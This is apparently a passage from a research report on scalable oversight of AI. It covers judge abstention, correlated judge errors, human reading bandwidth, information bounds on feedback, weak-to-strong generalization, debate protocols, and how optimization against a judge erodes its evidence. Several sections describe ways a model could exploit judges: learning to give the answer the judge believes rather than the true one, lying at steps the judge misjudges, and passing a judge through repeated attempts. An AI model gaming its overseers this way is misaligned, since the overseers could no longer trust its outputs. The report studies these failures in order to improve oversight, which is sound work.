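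Newer methods set the cutoff from labelled examples. *SCOPE* (2026) and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) both aim to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen target, such as 5%. In the second paper's tests, the observed error rate met the target in every configuration. But the best method in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reached its target for agreement with people in 94.8% of runs on one dataset and only 51.6% on another. An error rate of 5% corresponds to 4.2 bits, while a high-stakes decision may need 10 or 20. The guarantee also covers only questions like the labelled ones.

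Abstention also doesn't prevent confident mistakes. Judges often share these mistakes, so training against a panel could exploit them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested for shared mistakes using Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three ordinary language models made the same mistake 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

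The researchers simulated a system in which Jev decided the cases where its confidence was above a cutoff and passed the rest to one of these models. Accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they chose the cutoff using the test data. But on seven of nine test sets, the system matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

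## Do reading speed and the size of a verdict limit supervision?

A human judge reads much more slowly than an AI system writes, and the form of the verdict lets the judge send back very little information. Either could limit how well people supervise the system.

### How fast people take in information

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. How many bits a word carries depends on how predictable the text is. In 1951 Shannon estimated that a character of English carries about one bit for a reader who has seen the preceding text. At five characters per word, 238 words per minute is about 20 bits per second.

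*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates reading speed at 28 to 45 bits per second, based on how many letters the eyes cover at each pause. That range implies 336 to 540 words per minute, well above Brysbaert's average, so 20 bits per second is the safer figure for an ordinary judge. Even that is an upper limit, because it assumes the reader absorbs every character.

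Estimates of how fast speech conveys information depend heavily on how much context the listener has. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages all transmit about 39 bits per second, because the faster languages carry less information per syllable. Zheng and Meister note that this estimate leaves out much of the redundancy in language. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to predict each word of English conversation from the words before it, and estimated 13 bits per second.

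| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Following an English presentation | 13 |
| Reading at 238 words per minute (calculated) | 20 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

Zheng and Meister conclude from measurements like these that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. The 10-bit figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the entries in their table range from about 5 to 50. It also counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, so it includes which key a typist hits but not how hard.

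The main objection is that the limit does not apply to the unconscious control of the body, which carries most of a person's information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) attributes this objection to the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument for the limit was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Judging a debate is a conscious task, so the objection makes little difference here.

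### Three minutes of reading for a quarter of a bit

In the human debates at New York University, a judge read about 3,600 characters and gained about 0.24 bits of evidence. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per character, the transcript held about 3,600 bits, which is 15,000 times what the judge gained. Reading it would take three minutes at the average reading speed Brysbaert reported.

The ratio proves little by itself, even though it looks bad. Nearly all the bits in a transcript encode the debaters' choice of words, and a judge who starts at even odds can gain at most one bit, however good the arguments are. A better test is whether judges who read more learned more.

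Judges in the human consultancies went through more rounds and saw more of the story, but gained nothing measurable. In the later study by Khan and colleagues, extra rounds of debate did not make judges more accurate.

The losses came instead from honest debaters who used the evidence badly and from judges who missed or overrated what they read. Faster reading would not have fixed these problems, so the main limits on supervision were how well judges evaluated the text and what debaters chose to show them.

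Patience did matter, though, because some judges stopped too early. Reading was cheap in minutes but not in effort.

The judges lacked the hidden story because the experimenters withheld it, not because it was too long to read. At 27,700 characters, it would take about 21 minutes to read at the average speed for fiction.

### When reading does become the limit

Reading speed matters when the judge doesn't have time to read all the material that could change the verdict. At 238 words per minute, a person reads about 570,000 characters in an eight-hour day without a break. If a coding agent leaves a log of 10 million characters, one person would need more than 17 working days to read all of it.

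Suppose also that the log has an even chance of containing a fault, that any fault shows up in only one short passage, and that the judge would recognize it on sight. A judge who spends one day reading passages at random covers about 6% of the log and gains an average of 0.03 bits. If someone points to the right passage, the judge gains one bit in under a minute. Reading speed does limit supervision in this case, and protocols that direct the judge's reading can remove that limit.

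The file function is only a few lines long, but a judge who has never met that kind of security hole could miss the problem however long they looked. That judge needs an explanation rather than the extra time that helps the judge of the log.

Much ordinary review lies between these extremes. People could understand any single action if they studied it for long enough, but there are far too many actions to study. This may be a more common problem than actions too subtle for any human to understand, which discussions of scalable oversight tend to concentrate on. In that situation, overseers must trade the quality of their judgments against the time they spend, and a good protocol gives better judgments for the same number of hours.

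For example, suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 code changes a day. If each review takes fifty minutes, the median for OpenAI's contractors, reviewing them all would take 104 people working full time. A team of ten has less than five minutes per change, enough to read about 1,100 words if they do nothing else. The team can skim every change, study a tenth of them carefully, or use AI critiques to decide where to look.

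The New York stories allow a rough comparison of how much information judges get per minute from debate and from full reading. A debate verdict carried about 0.37 bits after three minutes of reading, or 0.12 bits per minute. An ideal judge who read the whole story would be right about 92.5% of the time, which amounts to 0.62 bits, but reading it takes 21 minutes, so the rate is only 0.03 bits per minute. Debate is the better choice for many unrelated questions of modest importance. Full reading is better when a single mistake would be very serious, or when the judge has a dozen questions about the same story. The comparison leaves out the time judges spent writing questions and waiting for replies, which would lower the rate for debate.

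Reviewers' response time is a separate constraint. Even if a company has enough reviewers to check every action eventually, its agents may sit idle while they wait for reviews.

If an action is subtle enough, checking it would use up the whole project's budget, so checking is impossible in practice. But for systems only slightly more capable than people, a dangerous action that nobody could detect even with unlimited effort seems much less likely than one that a reviewer would miss in a five-minute check.

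### Reading less on purpose

Older research treats the amount of information a judge takes in as a danger as well as a resource. In the late 2010s, Paul Christiano was developing iterated amplification, in which an overseer breaks a hard question into pieces and hands them to AI assistants trained to act as the overseer would. Researchers distinguished between a high-bandwidth overseer, who reads as much of the material as the time allowed permits (fifteen minutes to a day), and a low-bandwidth overseer, who accepts only messages from a fixed, limited set.

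The restriction was a security measure. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might corrupt an overseer who read them, and the corruption could then spread through all the copies working on the problem. If the set of possible messages is small enough, researchers can hope to check that none of them has this effect. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. These sets correspond to messages of 27 and 100 bits, or roughly 5 and 20 English words.

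A debate transcript of 3,600 characters is far above the unsafe level, so every judge described so far is a high-bandwidth overseer. A low-bandwidth overseer, who sees twenty words at a time, loses the ability to judge a text or a picture by seeing it whole. People often judge this way and cannot easily write down how they do it. A long enough lookup table could give the same answers as the low-bandwidth overseer. Somebody would have to work out explicit rules for splitting every difficult question into tiny parts, and nobody knows how to do that for moral or philosophical questions.

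### How much a verdict can carry

A judge who says which of two answers is better returns at most one bit. Ranking four answers returns up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. A 200-word written correction carries about 1,000 bits at Shannon's rate, though many of those bits concern phrasing.

Reading speed and the size of a verdict limit the size of the message. A yes-or-no verdict holds at most one bit, and one that is right 84% of the time gives the system only about 0.37 bits about the truth. If each comparison takes three minutes of reading, a judge reads more than 70,000 bits per hour and returns at most 20. A million comparisons would take 50,000 hours and yield no more bits than a person reads in 14 hours.

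Fano's inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, converts a shortage of bits into a minimum rate of error. Suppose a judge has one of M equally likely rules in mind, and a learner has to identify it from feedback that provides I bits. The uncertainty left afterwards is log₂ M − I. An informant could remove it by telling the learner whether its guess was right, which takes at most one bit, and naming the correct rule whenever the guess was wrong, which takes at most log₂ M bits. Therefore

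log₂ M − I ≤ 1 + (chance of error) × log₂ M

which rearranges to

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

With eight possible rules, the learner needs three bits to identify the right one. One yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, which implies that the learner must be wrong at least a third of the time. The lowest error rate it can achieve is much higher, at 75%, because a well-chosen question still leaves four possible rules and the learner has to guess among them.

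The bound is loose because it covers every kind of feedback that provides one bit on average. Feedback that reveals the rule a third of the time and is otherwise blank also provides one bit, and it leaves the learner wrong only 58% of the time. Whether the judge can answer more than one question about the same rule also matters a great deal, because even with yes-or-no answers, three good questions identify the rule with certainty.

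### Which assumptions carry the capacity bounds?

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies Fano's inequality to human feedback. What people want passes through two stages: they form a judgment, and then they express it as a label. The capacity C is the most information about the target that can get through the narrower of the two stages. If every wrong choice counts as one error, and C is measured in bits, Cao's bound becomes

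error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible targets and one bit per label, the error is at least 80%. The formula for this minimum does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot bring the error below it.

That would be a remarkable result, since developers have trained useful models on one-bit comparisons for years. It depends on the theorem's setup, in which each new question has its own target, drawn at random from the M options, and the learner must find it from a single label. Labels on other questions don't help because their targets are unrelated.

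Now suppose that all the labels concern the same target, such as one company's standard for acceptable code. If each of m labels adds up to C bits, the bound is

error ≥ 1 − (mC + 1) / log₂ M

and it falls to zero as m grows. Ten error-free verdicts on well-chosen examples can pick out one target from 1,024. With verdicts worth 0.37 bits each, it takes at least 27, and probably many more. So for anything that stays the same from one question to the next, labels do accumulate.

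Some targets are new each time. For example, whether this function is safe is a separate question from whether the last one was, and the judge may give only one verdict on it. But Cao's theorem also assumes that the target is independent of the context, meaning that the question contains no clue to the answer. A function's code determines whether it is safe, so a capable model can work out the answer without any label.

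Cao also gives an upper limit on error that depends on the same capacity. It is the error measured on the training data plus an allowance for learning from a limited sample. The capacity argument does not show that this allowance shrinks as labels accumulate. At one bit per label, even under favorable assumptions, it guarantees only that the allowance is at most about 0.59, on a scale where 1 means always wrong. The two limits together therefore provide little information about any actual training run. Cao acknowledges that using them would require measuring human capacity in each setting and checking the link between choices and losses.

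Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that error has a permanent minimum, without assuming a new target for every question. The theorem concerns a learner with unlimited data and perfect optimization. It assumes that the learner finds out about the truth only through human supervision, and that the model which best satisfies human raters is not the most accurate one. The learner then ends up with the model that best satisfies raters, and it remains less accurate than the most accurate model however much data it gets.

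The conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption. If training finds whatever pleases raters most, and that differs from the truth, the result will differ from the truth no matter how many bits each label carries. Suppose judges are right 84% of the time and their errors are random and equally common in both directions. Each label then carries 0.37 bits, but with enough labels the most common verdict on each kind of question is correct, and the learner's error can fall to zero. If all the judges share a mistaken belief, the most common verdict is wrong, and more labels will reinforce the error.

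The first assumption is also easy to violate. Rodriguez Dominguez proves that extra signals, such as the results of running code or searching for documents, can reduce the minimum error, and eliminate it if they determine the truth. The paper's test on human preference data adds little support, because its small reward models all did worse than chance. They picked the preferred answer 40% to 44% of the time with human labels alone and 44% to 47% with an added signal.

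Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, studies communication in the opposite direction, from a sender with a large memory to a receiver with a small one. In one example, the sender can distinguish 781 kinds of situation and the receiver only 289. If the receiver must respond correctly to every distinction the sender makes and all situations are equally common, the sender has to transmit log₂(781/289), or about 1.4 bits per step. At lower rates, no protocol can fully preserve the sender's intentions.

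Nixon mentions human oversight of AI as an application but describes such applications as qualitative unless they follow directly from a theorem. An overseer's job is also easier than the receiver's, because the receiver has to act on each distinction, while an overseer only has to notice those that separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. If a model detects a hundred differences between two safe plans, the overseer can ignore them all.

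### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

The strongest reply to the worry that verdicts carry too little information is that supervision may not have to teach the model anything. A model trained on a huge amount of text can already behave in many ways, and feedback may only have to select one. Picking one behavior out of a million takes about 20 bits, so at 0.37 bits per verdict it could take as few as 54 verdicts. But teaching a model the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, none of which it can work out, takes 1,000 bits, and no training method can reduce that.

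Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Their measure was

gap recovered = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model)

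where each term is an accuracy. If the weak model scores 60%, its student 72% and the correctly trained model 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover nothing.

The student models regularly outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 when the researchers also rewarded it for trusting its own confident answers. The weak labels could not have taught it to perform that well, so it must already have had most of the ability. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, students recovered much less of their ability.

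The researchers cautioned that this result may not hold for superhuman systems. GPT-4 was trained on vast amounts of text by people doing similar tasks, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring out. A future model may also be much better at predicting human mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting GPT-2's, and so more likely to copy them.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model, and tested it on 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random, which provides zero bits about whether an answer is right, raised it by 21.4 points. The paper traces the gain from random rewards to a quirk of the training algorithm that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason by writing out computer code, which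 worked well for it. Random rewards often did nothing for models from other families.

The gain may have involved memory as well as skill, because Wu and colleagues (2025) found signs in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen models had already seen many of these test problems. The rewards cannot have supplied the answers in either case.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris and colleagues (2026) allowed reinforcement learning to change only 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, so everything the model retained from its rewards had to fit into 208 bits. The model, a version of Qwen2.5, reached 91% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. It could already solve many such problems before this training, so the result shows how little information training needs to bring out an existing skill rather than create a new one.

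If a few hundred bits are enough, the size of a verdict is rarely the obstacle for skills a model already has. But the verdicts must also favor the right behavior. Suppose a model could learn to give either the answer it believes is true or the answer the judge believes is true. Choosing between these habits takes one bit. A capable model gives the same answer under both habits when the judge is right, so verdicts on those questions don't distinguish between them. Verdicts on questions the judge gets wrong favor the second habit.

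If the judge's errors are regular enough for the model to predict, more verdicts from the same judge would only strengthen the wrong choice. Verdicts on hard questions with independently known answers could favor honesty, but the developer would have to hope that the model does not learn to recognize those questions and behave differently on the rest.

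## Can reading a few bits settle a very large question?

A judge can find a fault in a very long log in under a minute if someone points to the right passage. The theory of debate is about what a judge could decide in the extreme case where both debaters are as skilled as possible and the judge reads only the few lines they end up disputing.

The theory began with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In their version, the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

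Such debates can be short because the debaters follow a single line of argument. Suppose a judge asks where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither of them brings up beaches or temperatures. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it, so one exchange between strong debaters is also evidence about the arguments they left out.

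Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an example about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when the true number is 172. The judge asks her how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 97 and 75, so if Alice's two figures add up to 173, at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and the process repeats. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For numbers up to 2^100, the debate takes 100 halvings, although the range contains about 10^30 numbers.

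This question belongs to PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Counting primes fits this limit because a computer can test the numbers one at a time and store only the total. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick computations can decide any question in PSPACE. A judge who checks one system's answer can decide only questions in NP, where a "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check. But perfect play may require more computing than is possible, and the researchers present the result as an analogy for debates between real systems.

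### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only four or six pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. The researchers had trained the judge to recognize digits from random pixels. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

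| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar names the lie first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar name a digit in advance accounted for about half of the improvement from debate with six pixels and more than two thirds of it with four. Without that requirement, debate with six pixels adds 15 points instead of 29.5. An honest debater who knows the liar will say 8 can reveal the pixels that best distinguish the true digit from an 8. A liar who can wait to see which wrong digit fits the revealed pixels is much harder to beat.

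An MNIST image takes 6,272 bits to store, and the positions and brightness of six pixels take about 106. A judge that sees those six pixels and chooses between two digits is right 88.9% of the time, which amounts to 0.50 bits by the same symmetric formula as before. The judge therefore gets half of the one available bit from less than 2% of the image. But the judge can trust those pixels completely, as judges of the hidden stories could trust verified quotations.

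The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let debaters reveal only pixels with some ink in them, so the honest side couldn't show that part of an 8 was missing.

### Checking one step in a trillion

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge has to read. They define a question's debate query complexity as the fewest bits the judge must read, across the question and the transcript, for the honest debater to be able to win every time. The judge can choose each bit based on the previous ones. The transcript can be any length, since only the bits read count.

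The main tool is cross-examination. Suppose the question is whether a computation outputs 0 or 1. Everyone knows the circuit, a list of simple operations called gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice argues for 0, and Bob argues for 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate. He picks one whose output does not follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice has written 1 there.
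3. The judge reads the gate's name, the output Alice wrote for it and its two inputs, and checks that gate alone.

If the right answer is 0, Alice can write out the computation honestly, and Bob has nothing to point to. If the right answer is 1, an honest record of the computation ends in 1, and Bob points to that final value. To make the record end in 0, Alice has to falsify at least one gate, and Bob points to a falsified gate.

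Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits, and the gate's output and two inputs are three more:

bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For example, take the input bits 1, 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 outputs 1 if the first two bits are both 1, and gate 2 does the same for the last two. Gate 3 outputs 1 if either of the others does, so the right answer is 1. To defend 0, Alice writes 0 for gates 1 and 3. Bob uses two bits to name gate 1. The judge reads Alice's 0 and the gate's two inputs, both 1, and sees that she is wrong.

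The judge has read five bits, one more than the entire input, so cross-examination is useless for a circuit this small. But doubling the number of gates adds only one bit to what the judge reads. With 2^40 gates, about a trillion, the judge reads at most 43 bits. At 20 bits per second, the rate for ordinary reading, this takes about two seconds, while reading Alice's full record would take about 1,700 years.

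There is also a minimum number of bits the judge must read. If a judge reads b bits and chooses each based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2^b positions the judge could ever read. When the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge might need to check any one of them, so b must be at least log₂(n). To decide whether a file of a million bits contains an odd number of ones, a judge has to read at least 20 bits. With cross-examination, 23 bits are enough, because a circuit of just under a million gates can compute the answer. If the judge may choose at random and be wrong up to a third of the time, the minimum falls by at most three bits.

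The paper's main theorem extends this to everything debate can decide. A question belongs to PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE, exactly when the number of bits the judge must read grows at most logarithmically with the question's length. To prove that few bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from a debate with a judge who reads everything. Alice writes out the computation this judge would do to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a faulty step in it.

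The paper concludes that a million-bit question needs only around 20 reads, however complex it is. That is too strong, because 20 is the minimum and the theorem allows any fixed multiple of it. The bound for a million-bit question is still tiny, at 43 bits if the full judge's computation takes n² gates and 103 bits if it takes n⁵.

### What the proof takes for granted

Few of the questions an overseer faces are already expressed as a circuit. To use cross-examination on the file function from the start of this report, someone would have to turn "does what the user asked" into a list of steps, each simple enough to check on its own.

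The theorem removes the size of the question as an obstacle, but its proof also assumes that the judge never gets the checked step wrong. If the judge is right about that step 84% of the time, the verdict is right 84% of the time, and a judge who reads 43 bits supplies 0.37 bits of information, the same amount as in the human debates about short stories.

Even 84% could be too optimistic, because Alice chooses where to lie. Suppose the judge checks nearly every step correctly but consistently misjudges one in a million. A record of a trillion steps contains about a million that this judge would get wrong, and Alice needs only one where a false value changes the final answer. Bob can point to that step and still lose. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work once judges passed some threshold of ability, and they left experiments to determine whether people are above it.

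The remaining assumption is that the debaters are skilled enough to find each other's mistakes. In the circuit example, this is reasonable, since Bob can run the circuit himself and compare the results with Alice's record. In other debates, Bob may know that Alice is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes described this difficulty in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no published method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he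 would have to factor the number to say which. If he guesses and picks a range without a factor, he loses the debate even though Alice's claim is false.

If Alice's argument has a single flaw and she divides the argument into ten parts in each of six rounds, Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the flaw by guessing. This problem also arose on its own in Barnes's experiments.

One reply is to make Alice write out her whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the debaters must produce a complete argument whose every step a person could check, given enough time. The honest debater then needs little more computation than the argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. But a programmer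 model defending a large code change would have to document why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance.

This method also allows for disagreement among people. In one example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn and leaves one out as flawed. The model must state how likely a person is to agree with that decision, say 75%. If its opponent challenges this estimate, the researchers ask human raters, and the model loses if the share who agree is too far from 75%.

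The number of human judgments needed is constant, but it can be very large. If a shift in people's answers changes the probability of the final result by no more than the same amount, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments to settle one challenge. This is because the stated probability has to be accurate to within one part in 600. A tighter proof would probably need fewer judgments.

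The 2025 paper instead uses prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and so on, until a human judges the last one. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right. She also earns points if Bob's probabilities in one round don't fit those from the round before.

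Suppose one of the ten parts of Alice's claim is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the overall claim is false and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that 90% is too low for some part, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. On average, she gains nothing from a flaw that neither debater can find.

The drawback is that an honest Alice needs an argument that is not too sensitive to small chances of error in its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if, whenever each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ.

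Suppose a conclusion is supported by ten studies and holds as long as at least six are sound. It is overturned only if five or more fail. On average at most 10ε of them fail, so the chance that five or more do is at most 10ε/5, or 2ε, and ρ is 2. In a proof with ten essential steps, any single failure is enough, so ρ is 10. With six rounds, developers would need on the order of 2⁶, or 64, debates about arguments like the ten-study one to get a useful training signal. For arguments like the proof they would need about 10⁶, or a million, which is no better than letting Bob guess.

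If the only correct argument is unstable, Alice loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. They suggest leaving mathematical claims to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The theorem also guarantees only that honesty is rewarded on average over many debates, not that the judge will be right about a particular question. Bob may need much more computation than Alice, since the amount the theorem allows him grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the current paper's authors found and corrected it.

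In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the second debater because they doubt that two models will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted system can convince a quick judge of any correct answer to a problem in PSPACE, and has almost no chance of convincing the judge of a wrong one. His result doesn't hold when some steps are human judgments, whose inner workings nobody can write down. No single-system method can cover every such computation, because if the outcome depends on every one of a million human answers, the judge has to check all of them.

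Chen and colleagues therefore limit themselves mainly to computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers changes. If that share is 1%, a dishonest system has to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result, and checking 299 answers at random would have a 95% chance of exposing it. (The real protocols are more complicated, because the system could also lie about which questions the computation asks.) Limiting the computations in this way also protects the result from a person who occasionally answers wrongly, whereas in cross-examination one wrong answer can decide the debate.

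### Guarantees for people who make mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* builds the judge's errors into the guarantee. One system defends a fixed claim, and a person runs a series of checks, rejecting the claim at the first failure. Let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim is certain to fail only if the check exposes the error and the person makes no mistake, so

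chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

Multiplying these bounds over all the checks limits the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the system uses. More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, either because the person makes a mistake or because the system gives an unusable reply.

In the paper's example, a system states the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. The person can multiply the matrices themselves, or multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results match. A wrong product passes the random check at most half the time. The researchers assume that the person does each random check correctly about 99% of the time but gets the full multiplication right only 93.8% of the time. The last column converts their figures into the minimum weight of evidence in an acceptance.

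| Method | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | Weight of an acceptance, at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | 3.9 |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | 4.8 |

If the person must accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, five is the only number of random checks guaranteed to meet both targets. Four could accept up to 6.5% of false claims, and six could reject more than 10% of true ones. The comparison with the full multiplication depends on the assumed reliabilities, because the full multiplication would also meet both targets if it were somewhat easier for the person.

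Random checks work badly when there is only one error. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements and breaks one of them. A judge who checks requirements at random, and is right 90% of the time, would need 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%. If a single failed check led to rejection, a correct schedule would almost certainly be rejected too, because the judge would wrongly fail about one check in ten. An opponent who had noticed the broken requirement could point to it, and the judge would confirm the error 90% of the time with a single check.

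Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out checks like these. The researchers ran simulations, but in these one model questioned another without prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers without a revision and 15% of its wrong ones. An acceptance was therefore 2.2 bits of evidence that an answer was correct. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Acceptance was slight evidence against an answer there, at −0.4 bits, though the difference between the two rates may be due to chance.

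### The cost of reaching agreement

Instead of checking an argument, a judge could exchange opinions with the AI system until the two agree. In 2005 Scott Aaronson proved that this can be surprisingly cheap for ideally rational agents who begin with the same prior. As Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, explains, the number of messages they need to come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is at most proportional to

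1 / (δε²)

They need on the order of 1,000 messages to agree within 10 percentage points at least 90% of the time, whether the situation has ten possible states or a trillion.

People and AI systems do not begin with the same prior. Without that assumption, Nayebi's guarantee for two agents and one task becomes

D + 1 / (ε²δ²)

again up to a constant factor, where D is the number of possible states. A situation with 40 independent yes-or-no features has 2^40 states, so the guarantee allows about a trillion messages. A faster method may exist, since this is an upper limit. Nayebi's lower bound shows only that the cost has to grow with the number of tasks and agents.

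Cross-examination handles a computation of 2^40 steps with 43 bits because the judge and the debaters already agree on what counts as a valid step, so they only have to find one invalid step. Nayebi's agents lack this agreement and must first build a shared prior. An overseer and an AI system are probably somewhere in between, with shared standards for checking code or arithmetic and fewer for judging whether a research plan is wise.

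Agreement also does not make an answer right. Two agents who start with the same mistaken prior can agree after a few messages and both be wrong.

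## What happens to the evidence when a stronger system is trained against the judge?

Most of the experiments described so far tested judges on answers from models that had not been trained to win those judges' approval. A score from such a test can overstate how much evidence the judge will gain once training begins. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer but the model rarely writes that kind, the weakness barely lowers the judge's score. Training rewards the model for every answer the judge accepts, so it makes these wrong answers more common.

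Choosing the best of several attempts, a simple form of optimization, can quickly make a judge's approval weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If a model makes 16 attempts at a question it cannot answer correctly, and the judge's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%, compared with 5% for a single attempt.

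By the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, choosing among 16 attempts applies little pressure. The divergence is the average of log₂(probability with selection / probability without it) over the answers that selection produces. The standard formula for the best of n attempts, in bits, is

selection pressure = log₂ n − 1.44 × (n − 1) / n

The formula gives 2.65 bits for 16 attempts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) points out that the true divergence can differ from this value. Here the true divergence is only 1.46 bits, because the judge's verdict sorts the attempts into two groups.

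The next table gives values for this judge, calculated on the assumption that the model always answers half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly.

| Attempts per question | Selection pressure, standard formula (bits) | Wrong answer gets past the judge | Weight of an acceptance (bits) | Information in the verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 4.17 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 19% | 2.43 | 0.63 |
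| 16 | 2.65 | 56% | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 4.58 | 96% | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Allowing four attempts does no harm on average, because right answers also get more chances to pass a judge who sometimes rejects them. With 64 attempts, the judge approves nearly everything, so the verdict provides almost no evidence about whether an answer is right.

Selection works much better on questions that the model sometimes gets right. Picking at random among the accepted attempts multiplies the odds of a right answer by 18, the ratio of 90% to 5%, however many attempts there are. If half of the attempts are right, about 95% of the accepted ones are right. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, only about 1.8% of the accepted ones are. Optimizing against a judge is therefore most dangerous on questions at or beyond the edge of the model's ability.

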